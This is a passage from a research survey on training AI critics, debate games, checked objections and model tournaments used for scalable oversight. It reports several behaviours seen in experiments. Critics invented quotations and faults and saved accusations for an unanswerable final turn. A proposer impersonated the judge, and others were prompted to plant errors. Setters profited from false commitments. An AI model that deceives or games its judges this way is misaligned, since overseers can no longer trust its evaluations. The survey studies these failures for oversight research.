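The critic reads the solution before responding, and in the basic game nobody answers the critic. The proposer has to write a solution that survives every possible objection, while the critic needs only one objection tailored to it. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues see this as a clear advantage for the critic. Experiments with two-sided debates often avoid the problem by having both sides speak at once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did so because earlier evidence suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. A proposer and a critic cannot start at the same time because the critic needs a solution to criticise.

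In the runs without word limits, the critic won almost every contest and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A critic that always wins is useless for training because the proposer gets no reward whether its answer is right or wrong.

The researchers responded by limiting the text the judge reads to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grows with the excess. The critic can still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy, although at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues chose these limits by tuning the game, so the result shows that debate training can work once someone has balanced the two sides. A developer on a new task would have to find the right balance again, possibly without an answer key to show when it was wrong.

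### A rebuttal helps a weaker judge

Letting the proposer reply takes the last word away from the critic. This made no difference in preliminary runs with the standard judge, because that judge was already performing reliably. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this weakened judge, verdicts stayed most reliable when there was a critique and a rebuttal, less so with a critique alone, and least with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as training under the standard judge with a critique alone.

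The weakened judge was less reliable than the standard one at the start, but with a rebuttal its verdicts got worse at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the starting reliability. That makes sense if a small reward for being right mainly slows learning, while a reward that keeps shrinking eventually disappears.

The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, though it also caught some real copying mistakes. In its rebuttals, the proposer learned to use capital letters, bold type and accusations of its own. Its solutions still improved, and the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

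### Models told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate could undo bad intentions of the kind a developer can write into a prompt. They told the proposer to solve each problem correctly in private, then plant a subtle error and present a convincing wrong answer. Early in training it followed these instructions, often clumsily. Some solutions reached conclusions that their own working did not support, and one contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

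As training went on, the proposer stopped following the instruction and solved the problems instead. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a normally instructed proposer, both with and without a critic, and debate again kept the judge more reliable. The researchers think solving the problems was an easier way to win. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer spent about the first 20% of training unlearning the instruction, then began to exploit the judge.

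In another run, the researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge, instructing the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge accepted them as real, yet the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as under ordinary instructions.

This is a mild test because training easily overrides a sentence in a prompt, as it also did with the fair-minded critic. A model that had already learned to deceive for its own reasons might be harder to change, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

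### Alternatives that failed

The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw only one, even though one might expect a correct solution to expose the faults of a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues found that comparison trained the model more efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred, but did not help the judge pick out the correct solution.

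Asking the proposer to number its steps and keep each one short also failed. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because formatting diverted some of the model's effort from the mathematics.

Another experiment helps explain why a single trick can spread so widely. With only a fifth of the training problems, a model trained on the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems, but a model trained on the judge's votes lost much less of its reward. Mathematical skills are often specific to one type of problem, while a comment posing as the judge works on every type. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach the model a habit that it uses everywhere.

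The researchers also tested whether the critic's tactics reflected a lack of ability. In tests with ground-truth labels, they froze the proposer and trained only the critic, and the results suggest that ability was not the problem. The critic could tell good solutions from bad but had trouble conveying this to the judge, which may have been too resistant to changing its verdicts, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from. Convincing the judge of the truth is also harder than the critic's usual task, because the critic has to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones and cannot rely on the same attack every time.

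### A worse judge and a better proposer

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment that another group ran at about the same time. Its debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, its judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and its problems came from the harder levels of a standard mathematics test. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of this test, which they think is why the other group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens.

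The critic in this experiment learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or below the standard of a proof, using emotive language and without identifying a fault. In a version where the critic spoke both before and after the proposer's rebuttal, it learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct and then to denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and after about 50 training steps its verdicts became much less accurate. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weak judge, the proposer's accuracy ended higher than in a run without a critic but lower than in a run that used the answer key.

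The reward gap explains how both can happen, especially because the training method in this experiment compared each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge, under the critic's influence, accepts only 40% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.225, so correct attempts score on average 0.175 above it and wrong ones 0.175 below. Subtracting the average cancels out the judge's general harshness, and the proposer learns only from the difference. If the critic had persuaded the judge to reject everything, all eight attempts would have scored 0 and the proposer would have had nothing to learn from, as in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

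The experiment is weak evidence that the critic caused the improvement. The comparison comes from one random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the run without a critic. When they replaced the Llama judge with a copy of the Qwen model, which could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, the different training methods gave similar results. The critic trained with the Qwen judge developed the same bad behaviors, but more slowly.

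One possible fix is to have both sides make their final statements simultaneously, so that neither can save an accusation for the end. The researchers were unsure whether changes like this would produce a robust game or only push the critic towards subtler tricks. Another option, discussed in the next section, is to penalise the critic for false objections.

### Selecting drafts as a stand-in for training

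Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which part of the game produced the result. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, proposed a cheaper test in 2026 based on best-of-n selection. The researchers sample many solutions to a question, draw n of them at random, and keep the one that the judge scores highest. The larger n is, the more the result depends on what the judge likes. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that selection picks it is

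(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

If a model is equally likely to give any of 50 answers, and a judge picks the one it likes most from n samples, the judge's favourite of all 50 is selected 2% of the time with n = 1, 18% with n = 10 and 33% with n = 20. The model never changes, but the selected answers shift towards the judge's preferences. Training would push the model in the same direction.

To include a critic, the researchers sampled 50 critiques of each solution and recorded the probability the judge assigned to the solution being correct after each critique. They modelled an unoptimised critic by weighting these critiques equally, and an optimised one by giving more weight to those that lowered the judge's score most. The proposer's selection then favours the solutions that score highest after critique. A third stage adds 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question takes about 52,500 calls to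 the debating model and costs about $500.

The 28 questions in the main experiment were programming tasks, formal proofs in the language Lean, and visual puzzles. To leave room for improvement, the researchers chose questions that the debating model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly in some attempts but no more than 60%. The judge was a weaker Qwen model that answered only "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability it gave to "yes".

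With no critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on the programming tasks, even as the judge approved more solutions. Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy on both the programming tasks and the proofs. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. To check that the gains did not come merely from using more text, the researchers gave a lone proposer a thinking budget to match the longest debate. Debate still did better than extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

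Optimising the critic made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. The same was true with other debating models and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those the model sometimes got right. This can happen because a better critic improves the outcome only where it changes how the judge ranks the solutions. Suppose the judge scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8, so the proposer's selection favours the wrong one. Ordinary critiques lower the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, so selection now favours the correct one. The harshest critiques lower them to 0 and 0.2, which gives the same ranking as ordinary critiques and therefore the same selection.

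On five of the ten programming questions, selecting stronger critiques raised accuracy, mostly because they were better at finding a specific input on which the program fails. One program used a guessed formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. A weak critique tried several small cases, concluded each time that the formula happened to be right, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger one tried two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and stated that the right answer was 4, which lowered the judge's confidence to 0.

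The right answer in that case is 5, because it takes one step to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its own figure was also wrong, and a judge that answers in one word could not check it. A false counterexample to a correct program might have been just as convincing to the judge. On another question, no critique found a working counterexample, and selecting the strongest critiques reduced accuracy.

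### Whether the critic has to learn

These results seem to conflict with those from Google DeepMind. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic working only from a prompt was enough. Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics did no better than no critic, or did worse, and conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer. They mention this only briefly, as a preliminary result, but it matters to the case for competition. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could use one without ever rewarding it for misleading the judge.

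The experiments differ in several ways that could account for the conflict.

| | Google DeepMind's training | Arcadia Alignment's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition mathematics | Programming, proofs and puzzles |
| Pressure on the proposer | Many rounds of changes to the model | Best of up to 20 drafts |
| Critiques behind each solution's score | One, with eight votes by the judge | An average over 50 |
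| Judge | Reasons before each vote | Answers in one word |
| Tricks that spread between questions | Possible | Impossible |

The most important difference is probably the pressure on the proposer. Selection doesn't change the model, but training can teach a proposer to produce more of whatever a fixed critic overlooks. A rare trick, such as impersonating the judge, can then become common. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a trained critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to exploit the untrained one. In some of its experiments, accuracy with a critic was just beginning to fall at the strongest selection, as it might if such exploitation were about to begin.

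Extra critiques can give a steadier average or find a more damaging attack, and a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post separated these two effects. Averaging had a large effect, while searching for the strongest attack had almost none, except on programming tasks with a rebuttal. The "unoptimised" critic was therefore in effect a panel of 50 critiques for every solution. In the DeepMind runs, a solution normally received only one critique, and a frozen critic that is helpful on average may be too erratic to learn from with so few.

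The judge's reasoning seems to matter less. Arcadia Alignment repeated its programming experiment with a judge that reasoned before answering and voted eight times, and the critic still needed no optimisation.

Finally, as Elasky and colleagues found with fixed models, a critic needs knowledge the judge lacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was considerably stronger than its judges. In the DeepMind study, the model in training started out slightly worse at the task than its judge, so a critic frozen at that level would have had little to add, while one that trained with the proposer could become more useful.

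Settling the question would require training the same proposer against both a frozen critic and a learning one, with the same judge and tasks. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its selection method with full training runs.

### Errors that a short critique cannot show

The argument for tolerating a dishonest critic is that developers discard its comments and keep only the proposer's first answer. Kenton and colleagues add that an unfair advantage for the critic makes the game conservative, because the proposer's solution must be convincing enough to survive an opponent who will say anything. The proposer improved in all of these experiments despite the critics' behaviour, which supports this view.

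But the game worked only after the researchers had restricted the critic, and Kenton and colleagues concede that the restriction may also stop it from raising substantive objections, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. A critic can point out a false solution to an equation in 20 words, but other errors take a page to explain, and under a limit of 100 words the critic may identify such an error and still be unable to demonstrate it. The proposer is penalised less for these errors, so training may gradually favour them. The limit would then protect the judge from the critic's tricks but leave it vulnerable to the proposer's best-hidden mistakes.

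The mathematics experiments are not well suited to detecting this, because they count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning. This also makes judging harder. An argument with a real gap can still reach the right answer, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether it did. Debate is meant for tasks such as judging open-ended research, where there may be no final answer to check and persuasive but empty arguments may be harder to recognise. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing small models on such tasks, with a much stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. That would reveal errors the stronger model can detect, but not those it shares with the models it is checking.

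## Training critics whose objections are checked

The critics in the last section learned to nitpick and bluster because their reward rose as the judge's opinion of an answer fell. A designer can instead have each objection checked and reward the critic only for the true ones. A person or another system has to do the checking, so where the method is useful depends on how much time and effort that takes.

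### Invented faults in assisted review

Model critics invent faults even when they aren't rewarded for winning. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to imitate people's criticisms of summaries. It had to criticise every summary, even a perfect one. Readers who saw eight of its criticisms beside a summary reported about 50% more faults than readers who saw none.

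That might only mean that the readers believed false criticisms. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and note the flaw they had planted in each. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of assisted readers' criticisms valid, against 73% for unassisted readers. But assisted readers made more criticisms, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

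McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved on to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) and trained the critic by reinforcement learning. Contractors planted a bug in a program ChatGPT had written, recorded what it was, and ranked several critiques of the program. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the critic was trained to score highly on it. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew what the bug was. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

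The trained critic caught many more planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did. One task was to open a file only if it was inside the folder /safedir. The program checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called /safedir2. The critic spotted this, but it also complained that the program opened files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing.

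Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that could adjust the balance between the two, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. People who edited the critic's draft got a better balance than the critic alone could reach at any setting. The critic's reward was based on people's opinions, so an invented bug lowered the reward only if a contractor recognised it as invented.

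### Paying for a fault that a check confirms

*RLAC* replaces the rater's opinion with a check of the critic's objection. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, and checking them all takes a lot of work. The critic therefore picks one sentence and states, in a few words, the claim in it that is most likely to be false. A validator first confirms that the claim appears in that sentence, so the critic can't object to a claim that isn't there. It then compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the proposer, which wrote the biography, earns 0. Otherwise the proposer earns 1 and the critic 0.

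This is still a constant-sum reward, and the critic still objects to every answer because its instructions require it to. But an accurate validator rejects false objections, so a fully correct biography always earns 1, while a flawed one earns 0 whenever the critic finds a flaw. The average reward gap between correct and flawed answers is therefore s, the chance that the critic finds a real fault in a flawed answer. If the validator errs at random with probability e, the gap shrinks to s(1 − 2e). With s = 0.4, the gap is 0.4 for a perfect validator, 0.32 for one that is wrong 10% of the time, and 0 for one that is wrong half the time. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts ended slightly below where it started.

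Real validators make systematic mistakes. A critic gets the same reward for objecting to a true claim that the validator wrongly marks as false as it does for finding a real error, so it may learn to look for such claims.

The table shows the main result for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model writing eight-sentence biographies.

| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Facts checked in training |
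|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Scores from a fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check the one fact the critic names | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic cut the number of checks by more than four-fifths without lowering accuracy. But in the first rounds it often flagged correct facts as wrong, and the biographies got slightly worse before they improved.

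The researchers also tried a frozen critic, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The share of correct facts reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% reached with a critic that kept training. But the biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6, so the proposer had partly learned to say less. The reward rule allows this because it rewards a proposer for having no provable fault, not for including more information. By the end, about 19% of the frozen critic's accusations were true, compared with about 40% of the trained critic's.

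For code, the critic writes one test input on which it expects the program to fail. Training this way raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on a large set of ready-made tests raised it slightly less, to 55.9. The critic's method also used far less data and testing, with about 2,000 problems instead of 22,000 and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

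A frozen critic became less useful here too. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. These rates are clearer evidence that a critic has to keep learning than the final scores are. On the one benchmark where the researchers compared the two approaches, the proposer trained with the learning critic scored 93.3% and the one trained with the frozen critic scored 92.1%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

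### An auditor with nothing left to find

When every check takes substantial resources, a designer may want the critic to decide when checking is worthwhile. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this case in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, using a model from the economics of law enforcement. The proposer can give an honest answer or a plausible wrong one that ordinary training may have made attractive. The critic, which they call an auditor, decides whether to investigate.

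Suppose the auditor earns 1 for catching a wrong answer, pays 0.1 for every investigation, and loses another 0.5 if the answer turns out to be right. If the proposer is honest 60% of the time, an investigation earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0 on average. Once the proposer is honest more often than that, investigating loses money, so the auditor should stop. The proposer can then cheat safely, which gives the auditor a reason to start looking again. The two are in balance only when

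share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of looking) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

share of answers investigated = proposer's gain from cheating / penalty for being caught

If the proposer gains 0.5 by cheating and loses 2 when caught, the auditor investigates 25% of answers. Raising the penalty to 5 cuts investigations to 10%, but the proposer is still honest only 60% of the time, because the auditor needs the same number of wrong answers to make investigating worthwhile. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 3 increases the share of honest answers to 83%.

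The designer would prefer a proposer that is always honest and an auditor that hardly ever has to investigate. That combination is not an equilibrium, and training may not settle even at the equilibrium. But models change gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as training proceeds to keep the pair near the behaviour they want. After each round, a controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that have worked well but still trying those whose effects are uncertain. It scores each set on the designer's own scale, which gives about 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong answer it catches, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong answer it misses. The scale therefore penalises both an auditor that never investigates and one that always objects, with the largest penalty for missed wrong answers.

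In the experiment, the proposer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote a program or declined, and the auditor wrote a single test meant to break the program or stayed silent. When the rewards were adjusted during training, the share of held-out attempts in which the proposer submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With either of two fixed sets of rewards, or with a proposer trained alone, the share ended between 59.8% and 62.2%.

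Part of this improvement came from the proposer declining to answer. On 400 new programming tasks, it submitted wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward. The programs it did submit were more reliable, but it solved fewer tasks overall than the fixed-reward model, and on the designers' own scale it did worse than the model before training. Each method had only one training run. The main comparisons pair adjusted rewards with an auditor, so they don't isolate the auditor's contribution.

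### Subtracting what the others scored

*MADA-RL* rewards critics relative to other models, in a way that might seem to encourage disagreement. Three proposers answer a mathematics problem, and three critics read those answers before giving their own. Apart from a small adjustment for length, a critic's reward is 2 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus twice the share of proposers that were right.

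| Proposers who were right | Critic's reward if right | Critic's reward if wrong | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

This rule works like the difference rule described earlier. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the critic's answer, so the critic should give the answer it considers most likely, even if all three proposers have already given it.

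The critics cannot affect that amount, because the researchers recorded the proposers' accuracy before training the critics. If the proposers answered again after reading the critics' objections, a critic could gain by misleading them.

In theory, subtracting a fixed amount for each question affects only how noisy training is, not its average direction. The results are consistent with that. With the subtraction, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 39.9% for the original model to 41.9%. Without it, accuracy was 41.1%. The 0.8-point difference could be chance (p = 0.095). The critics corrected the proposers on 19.6% of questions, but a model with no critic training did so on 19.3% in the same role.

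### Rewarding a change of answer

Criticism can fail to help, or do harm, because the proposer ignores a correct objection or accepts a wrong one. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that receives the criticism. The model answers a science question, reads a short comment, and answers again. The comment may disagree, ask the model to check its answer, or approve. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The comments contain no scientific information, and their tone is unrelated to whether the first answer was correct.

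These weights favour keeping the first answer. Suppose the model estimates that its first answer has a 40% chance of being right and an alternative has a 50% chance. Keeping the first answer earns an average reward of 0.18 and switching earns 0.09, even though the alternative is more likely to be right. Switching earns a higher average reward only if the alternative is more than about 1.45 times as likely to be right as the first answer, which here means above 58%. A reward for the final answer alone would favour switching whenever the alternative's chance was above 40%.

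The reward weights also favor correcting a mistake over never making one, so a model might learn to start with a deliberate mistake. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by applying the reward mainly to the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell by about 1 point for a 4-billion-parameter model and rose by about 1 point for a 9-billion-parameter one, so there is no clear sign that the models learned to make deliberate mistakes.

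Accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger. For the larger model, the share of questions it corrected rose from 2.8% to 13.5%, but the share it changed from right to wrong also rose, from 2.7% to 4.6%. Much of both increases came from an extra model that reads the candidate answers and settles on a final one. Before the researchers added it, the larger model corrected 8.1% of questions and changed only 1.7% from right to wrong. Rewarding only the final answer increased both shares by about the same amount, so accuracy didn't improve.

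Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, explicitly penalize contrarianism. Their model chooses between two answers after reading a claim such as "90% of people choose B". It receives a reward of 1 for a right answer. If the claim favors the wrong answer, the model gets a bonus for resisting it and an equal penalty for following it. If the claim favors the right answer, the model gets a separate penalty for rejecting it.

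The contrarian penalty is needed because the bonus alone would reward the model for disagreeing with the crowd even when the crowd is probably right. If the bonus is 0.5 and there is no contrarian penalty, the model gains by rejecting the crowd's answer whenever it thinks the crowd has more than a 1 in 3 chance of being wrong. A contrarian penalty of 1, twice the bonus, raises that threshold to 1 in 2. A smaller penalty leaves some reward for disagreeing, and a larger one encourages conformity.

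The crowd also has to be right half the time in training. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on false claims, the share of its answers that stayed the same after it read a false claim rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but the share that stayed the same after a true claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The model had learned to oppose the crowd instead of ignoring it. With a balanced mix, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3% after false claims and from 83.8% to 91.9% after true ones. A critic trained only against a poor proposer could likewise learn to oppose whatever it proposes, since the proposer's answers would reliably be wrong.

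### Where the check comes from

Each of these rewards depends on Wikipedia, program tests or an answer key, which a developer could also use to train the proposer directly. Checked rewards are therefore most useful if they reduce the number of checks needed, as in the biography experiment, or if a critic trained on checkable tasks remains honest and useful on tasks that can't be checked.

McAleese and colleagues have some evidence of such transfer. They ran their code critic on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second reviewer lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported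 a problem, and its wording may have swayed the reviewer. Even so, most of the problems it reported did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

Critiques did not significantly help contractors judge harder code. The researchers collected one working and one failing solution to each of a set of difficult contest problems and asked contractors to pick the working one in 20 minutes without running the code. The model had needed many attempts to find a working solution, while the critic had one try at finding the bug.

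Designers can plant errors in a piece of work so that they know where some of its faults are, even without an answer key for the whole task. But people plant different errors from the ones models make, and McAleese and colleagues' critic learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the planted ones. Designers also can't tell from the planted errors whether the critic's other objections are true.

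Another remedy is to check a random sample of objections. Suppose the designer checks one in 20 and gives the critic no reward or penalty for the rest. The expected reward for a true objection and the expected penalty for a false one both fall to a twentieth, so the critic should object at the same confidence as before, c/(1 + c) for a penalty of c, provided it cannot tell which objections the designer will check. Training becomes slower and noisier. If the designer can check only easy cases, the critic may learn to be careful only with those.

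The same limit applies to deterring the proposer. When the verdict can be wrong, the required rate of investigation in Agarwal and colleagues' model is inversely proportional to the verdict's reward gap. In the earlier example, with a gain of 0.5 from cheating and a penalty of 2, a perfect verdict requires investigating 25% of answers. With a gap of 0.4, the requirement is 62.5%, and with a gap of 0.2, even investigating every answer is not enough. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers the requirement at that gap to 50%, but the heavier penalty also applies to every right answer that the verdict wrongly condemns.

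The most promising remedy is to require objections that someone can test, as *RLAC* does, even if nobody can test the whole answer. This suits answers with one identifiable fault, but it can't catch a biography that leaves out a criminal conviction, because there is no false sentence to point to. McAleese and colleagues add that a real bug may be spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain. In such cases the critic is unlikely to name a provable fault, and the proposer gets little reward for avoiding one.

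## Tournaments and panels in which models grade one another

RLAC rewards a critic only for objections that someone can test. Tournaments have a similar requirement for questions. One model writes a problem whose answer a computer can check, and the other models try to solve it.

### Problems that models set for one another

In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, each question is a short program, and the models predict its output. Running the program gives the right answer, so no model's opinion affects the score. Six models, ranging from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Sonnet 4, played 50 rounds. In each round, every model writes one question with nine wrong options, and all six answer every question, including their own. A question counts only if its program runs without errors. It must also differ enough from the model's earlier questions, so that a model can't repeat one successful question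 50 times.

Each model answers the same question many times, because models can guess and the order of the options affects their answers. Each time, the right answer and three of the wrong ones appear in a new order. If two models' success rates on a question differ by at least 5 percentage points, the model with the higher rate wins. Otherwise they draw. These results go into TrueSkill, a rating system like Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead, while some of the others were too close to separate.

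The researchers then tested whether weaker models can rank stronger ones. Four of the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Haiku models) wrote all the questions, and Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 only answered them. These questions were enough to separate the two Sonnet models. When the Sonnet models also wrote questions, the ranking hardly changed.

This is possible because the model that writes a question doesn't have to know the answer, since running the code gives it. Gemini and the two Haiku models began by writing questions they could not answer, and Haiku 3.5 never wrote one that it could answer reliably. The result is therefore weaker evidence for oversight of long proofs or essays, where an examiner who doesn't know the answer has nothing to run. The code questions are also useless for testing a model that can run programs itself.

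The researchers also wanted questions that only their author could answer, but the scoring in the instructions doesn't directly reward writing them. A model gets 1 point for a valid question and 1 point for every correct answer, whoever wrote the question, so its total is the same whether or not its rivals solve its question. A hard question helps only its rank, by denying its rivals points. Both Sonnet models did write harder questions as the game went on. But in a smaller game with four models, showing the players more of the earlier questions and results barely changed the ranking.

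Models also seemed to write questions that suited themselves. The researchers kept only questions that the model that wrote them answered correctly more than 55% of the time. Four of the six models did best on their own questions, relative to the other models, and Sonnet 3.5 came close. Part of this effect comes from the selection. If two equally good models each know the answers to a random half of all questions, and we keep only the questions that the author knows, the author scores 100% and its rival scores 50%, even if neither favours itself when writing questions. A tournament that requires authors to solve their own questions would select in a similar way, so it would give every author an advantage on its own questions.

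In one of the seven games in *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025), a program picks a whole number up to 1,000 and asks a model to write a mathematics question with that answer. Before an opponent tries the question, the model must solve it without seeing the number. Across 13 models, opponents answered wrongly in fewer than 10% of games, because the models rarely managed to write a question that was both valid and hard. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a newer tournament of this kind, splits the writing of problems into three stages and has every model solve the problems that all the others wrote.

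### Paying for disagreement

In a contest between two models, a question can be hard for reasons that have little to do with skill. The author can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, or ask what number it is thinking of. The newsletter arxiviq, in *measuring intelligence beyond human*, describes a game called SepaRank, which Jerry Han and colleagues at Princeton designed in 2026 to make such questions worthless. One model sets a yes-or-no question for a panel of solvers, and each solver states its probability that the answer is "yes". The setter earns four times the variance of those probabilities:

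setter's reward = 4 × the average of (each solver's probability − the panel's mean probability)²

The largest possible variance is 0.25, so multiplying by four puts the reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Four solvers' probabilities of "yes" | Mean | Variance | Setter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
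| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each solver's penalty is the square of the difference between its probability and the answer, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". This is a proper scoring rule, so a solver does best by reporting its actual probability estimate. If a question depends on a secret number that only the setter has, solvers do best to answer 0.5, and the setter earns nothing. The setter also earns nothing for a question that every solver can answer.

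The setter's reward doesn't depend on which solvers are right. For example, a setter might ask whether the real solutions of √(x + 6) = x add up to 1. If two solvers check −2 and confidently say "no", and two forget to check and confidently say "yes", the setter earns 1, and the question has separated careful solvers from careless ones. But the setter earns just as much for an ambiguous question that half the panel reads one way and half the other. If all four solvers make the same mistake, the setter earns nothing, even though that is the question an overseer would most want to know about.

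The setter commits to "yes" or "no", and the game scores the solvers against that commitment even if it is false. In one version, the question is a program that returns 0 or 1, and the setter still decides which answer counts. The researchers ran these programs and found that 87% of the commitments were true. The false ones earned the setters 2.4 times as much as the true ones.

A false commitment can't change the probabilities that solvers have already given, but it can affect their later forecasts because all the players can see the record of earlier rounds. The scoring rule rewards solvers for honestly forecasting what the setter will commit to. Suppose a setter has lied in about half of its rounds and now asks whether 2 + 2 is 4. Solvers who take the question at face value say 1, and solvers who expect another lie say 0. The setter can earn up to 1 for a question that everyone can answer,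 unless the whole panel notices the pattern and says 0.5. When the researchers let solvers reason at length and see who had set each question, one noticed the pattern and said 0.5. Another predicted an answer that it believed to be false, because the same rival had always committed to "yes" on such questions.

Eleven models played ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers on each panel. A model's score combined its results as setter and as solver. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first, and arxiviq reports that it was also the least honest setter, making false commitments 41% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was the third-best solver but came fifth overall in the version with programs. It put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, so solvers tended to agree on the answer and it earned almost nothing as a setter.

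The final ranking nevertheless had a correlation of 0.94 with an average of established benchmarks. Rewarding disagreement therefore seems to measure general ability fairly well, though setters gain from misleading questions as well as hard ones. Using the programs' true output would remove the gain from false commitments, but it would limit the game to questions that a computer can settle. Setters also copied questions that had worked for others. In the version with ordinary questions, duplicates rose from 3% of questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

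### Judging against a written constitution

Computers can't settle whether a reply is kind, so *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has a group of models judge one another against a written list of principles, called a constitution. One of the principles for kindness is to prefer the response that considers everyone it might affect. Two models reply to the same question, often one that somebody had posted on Reddit. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each reply, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The models that reply aren't shown the principles, and the judge isn't told which model wrote which reply.

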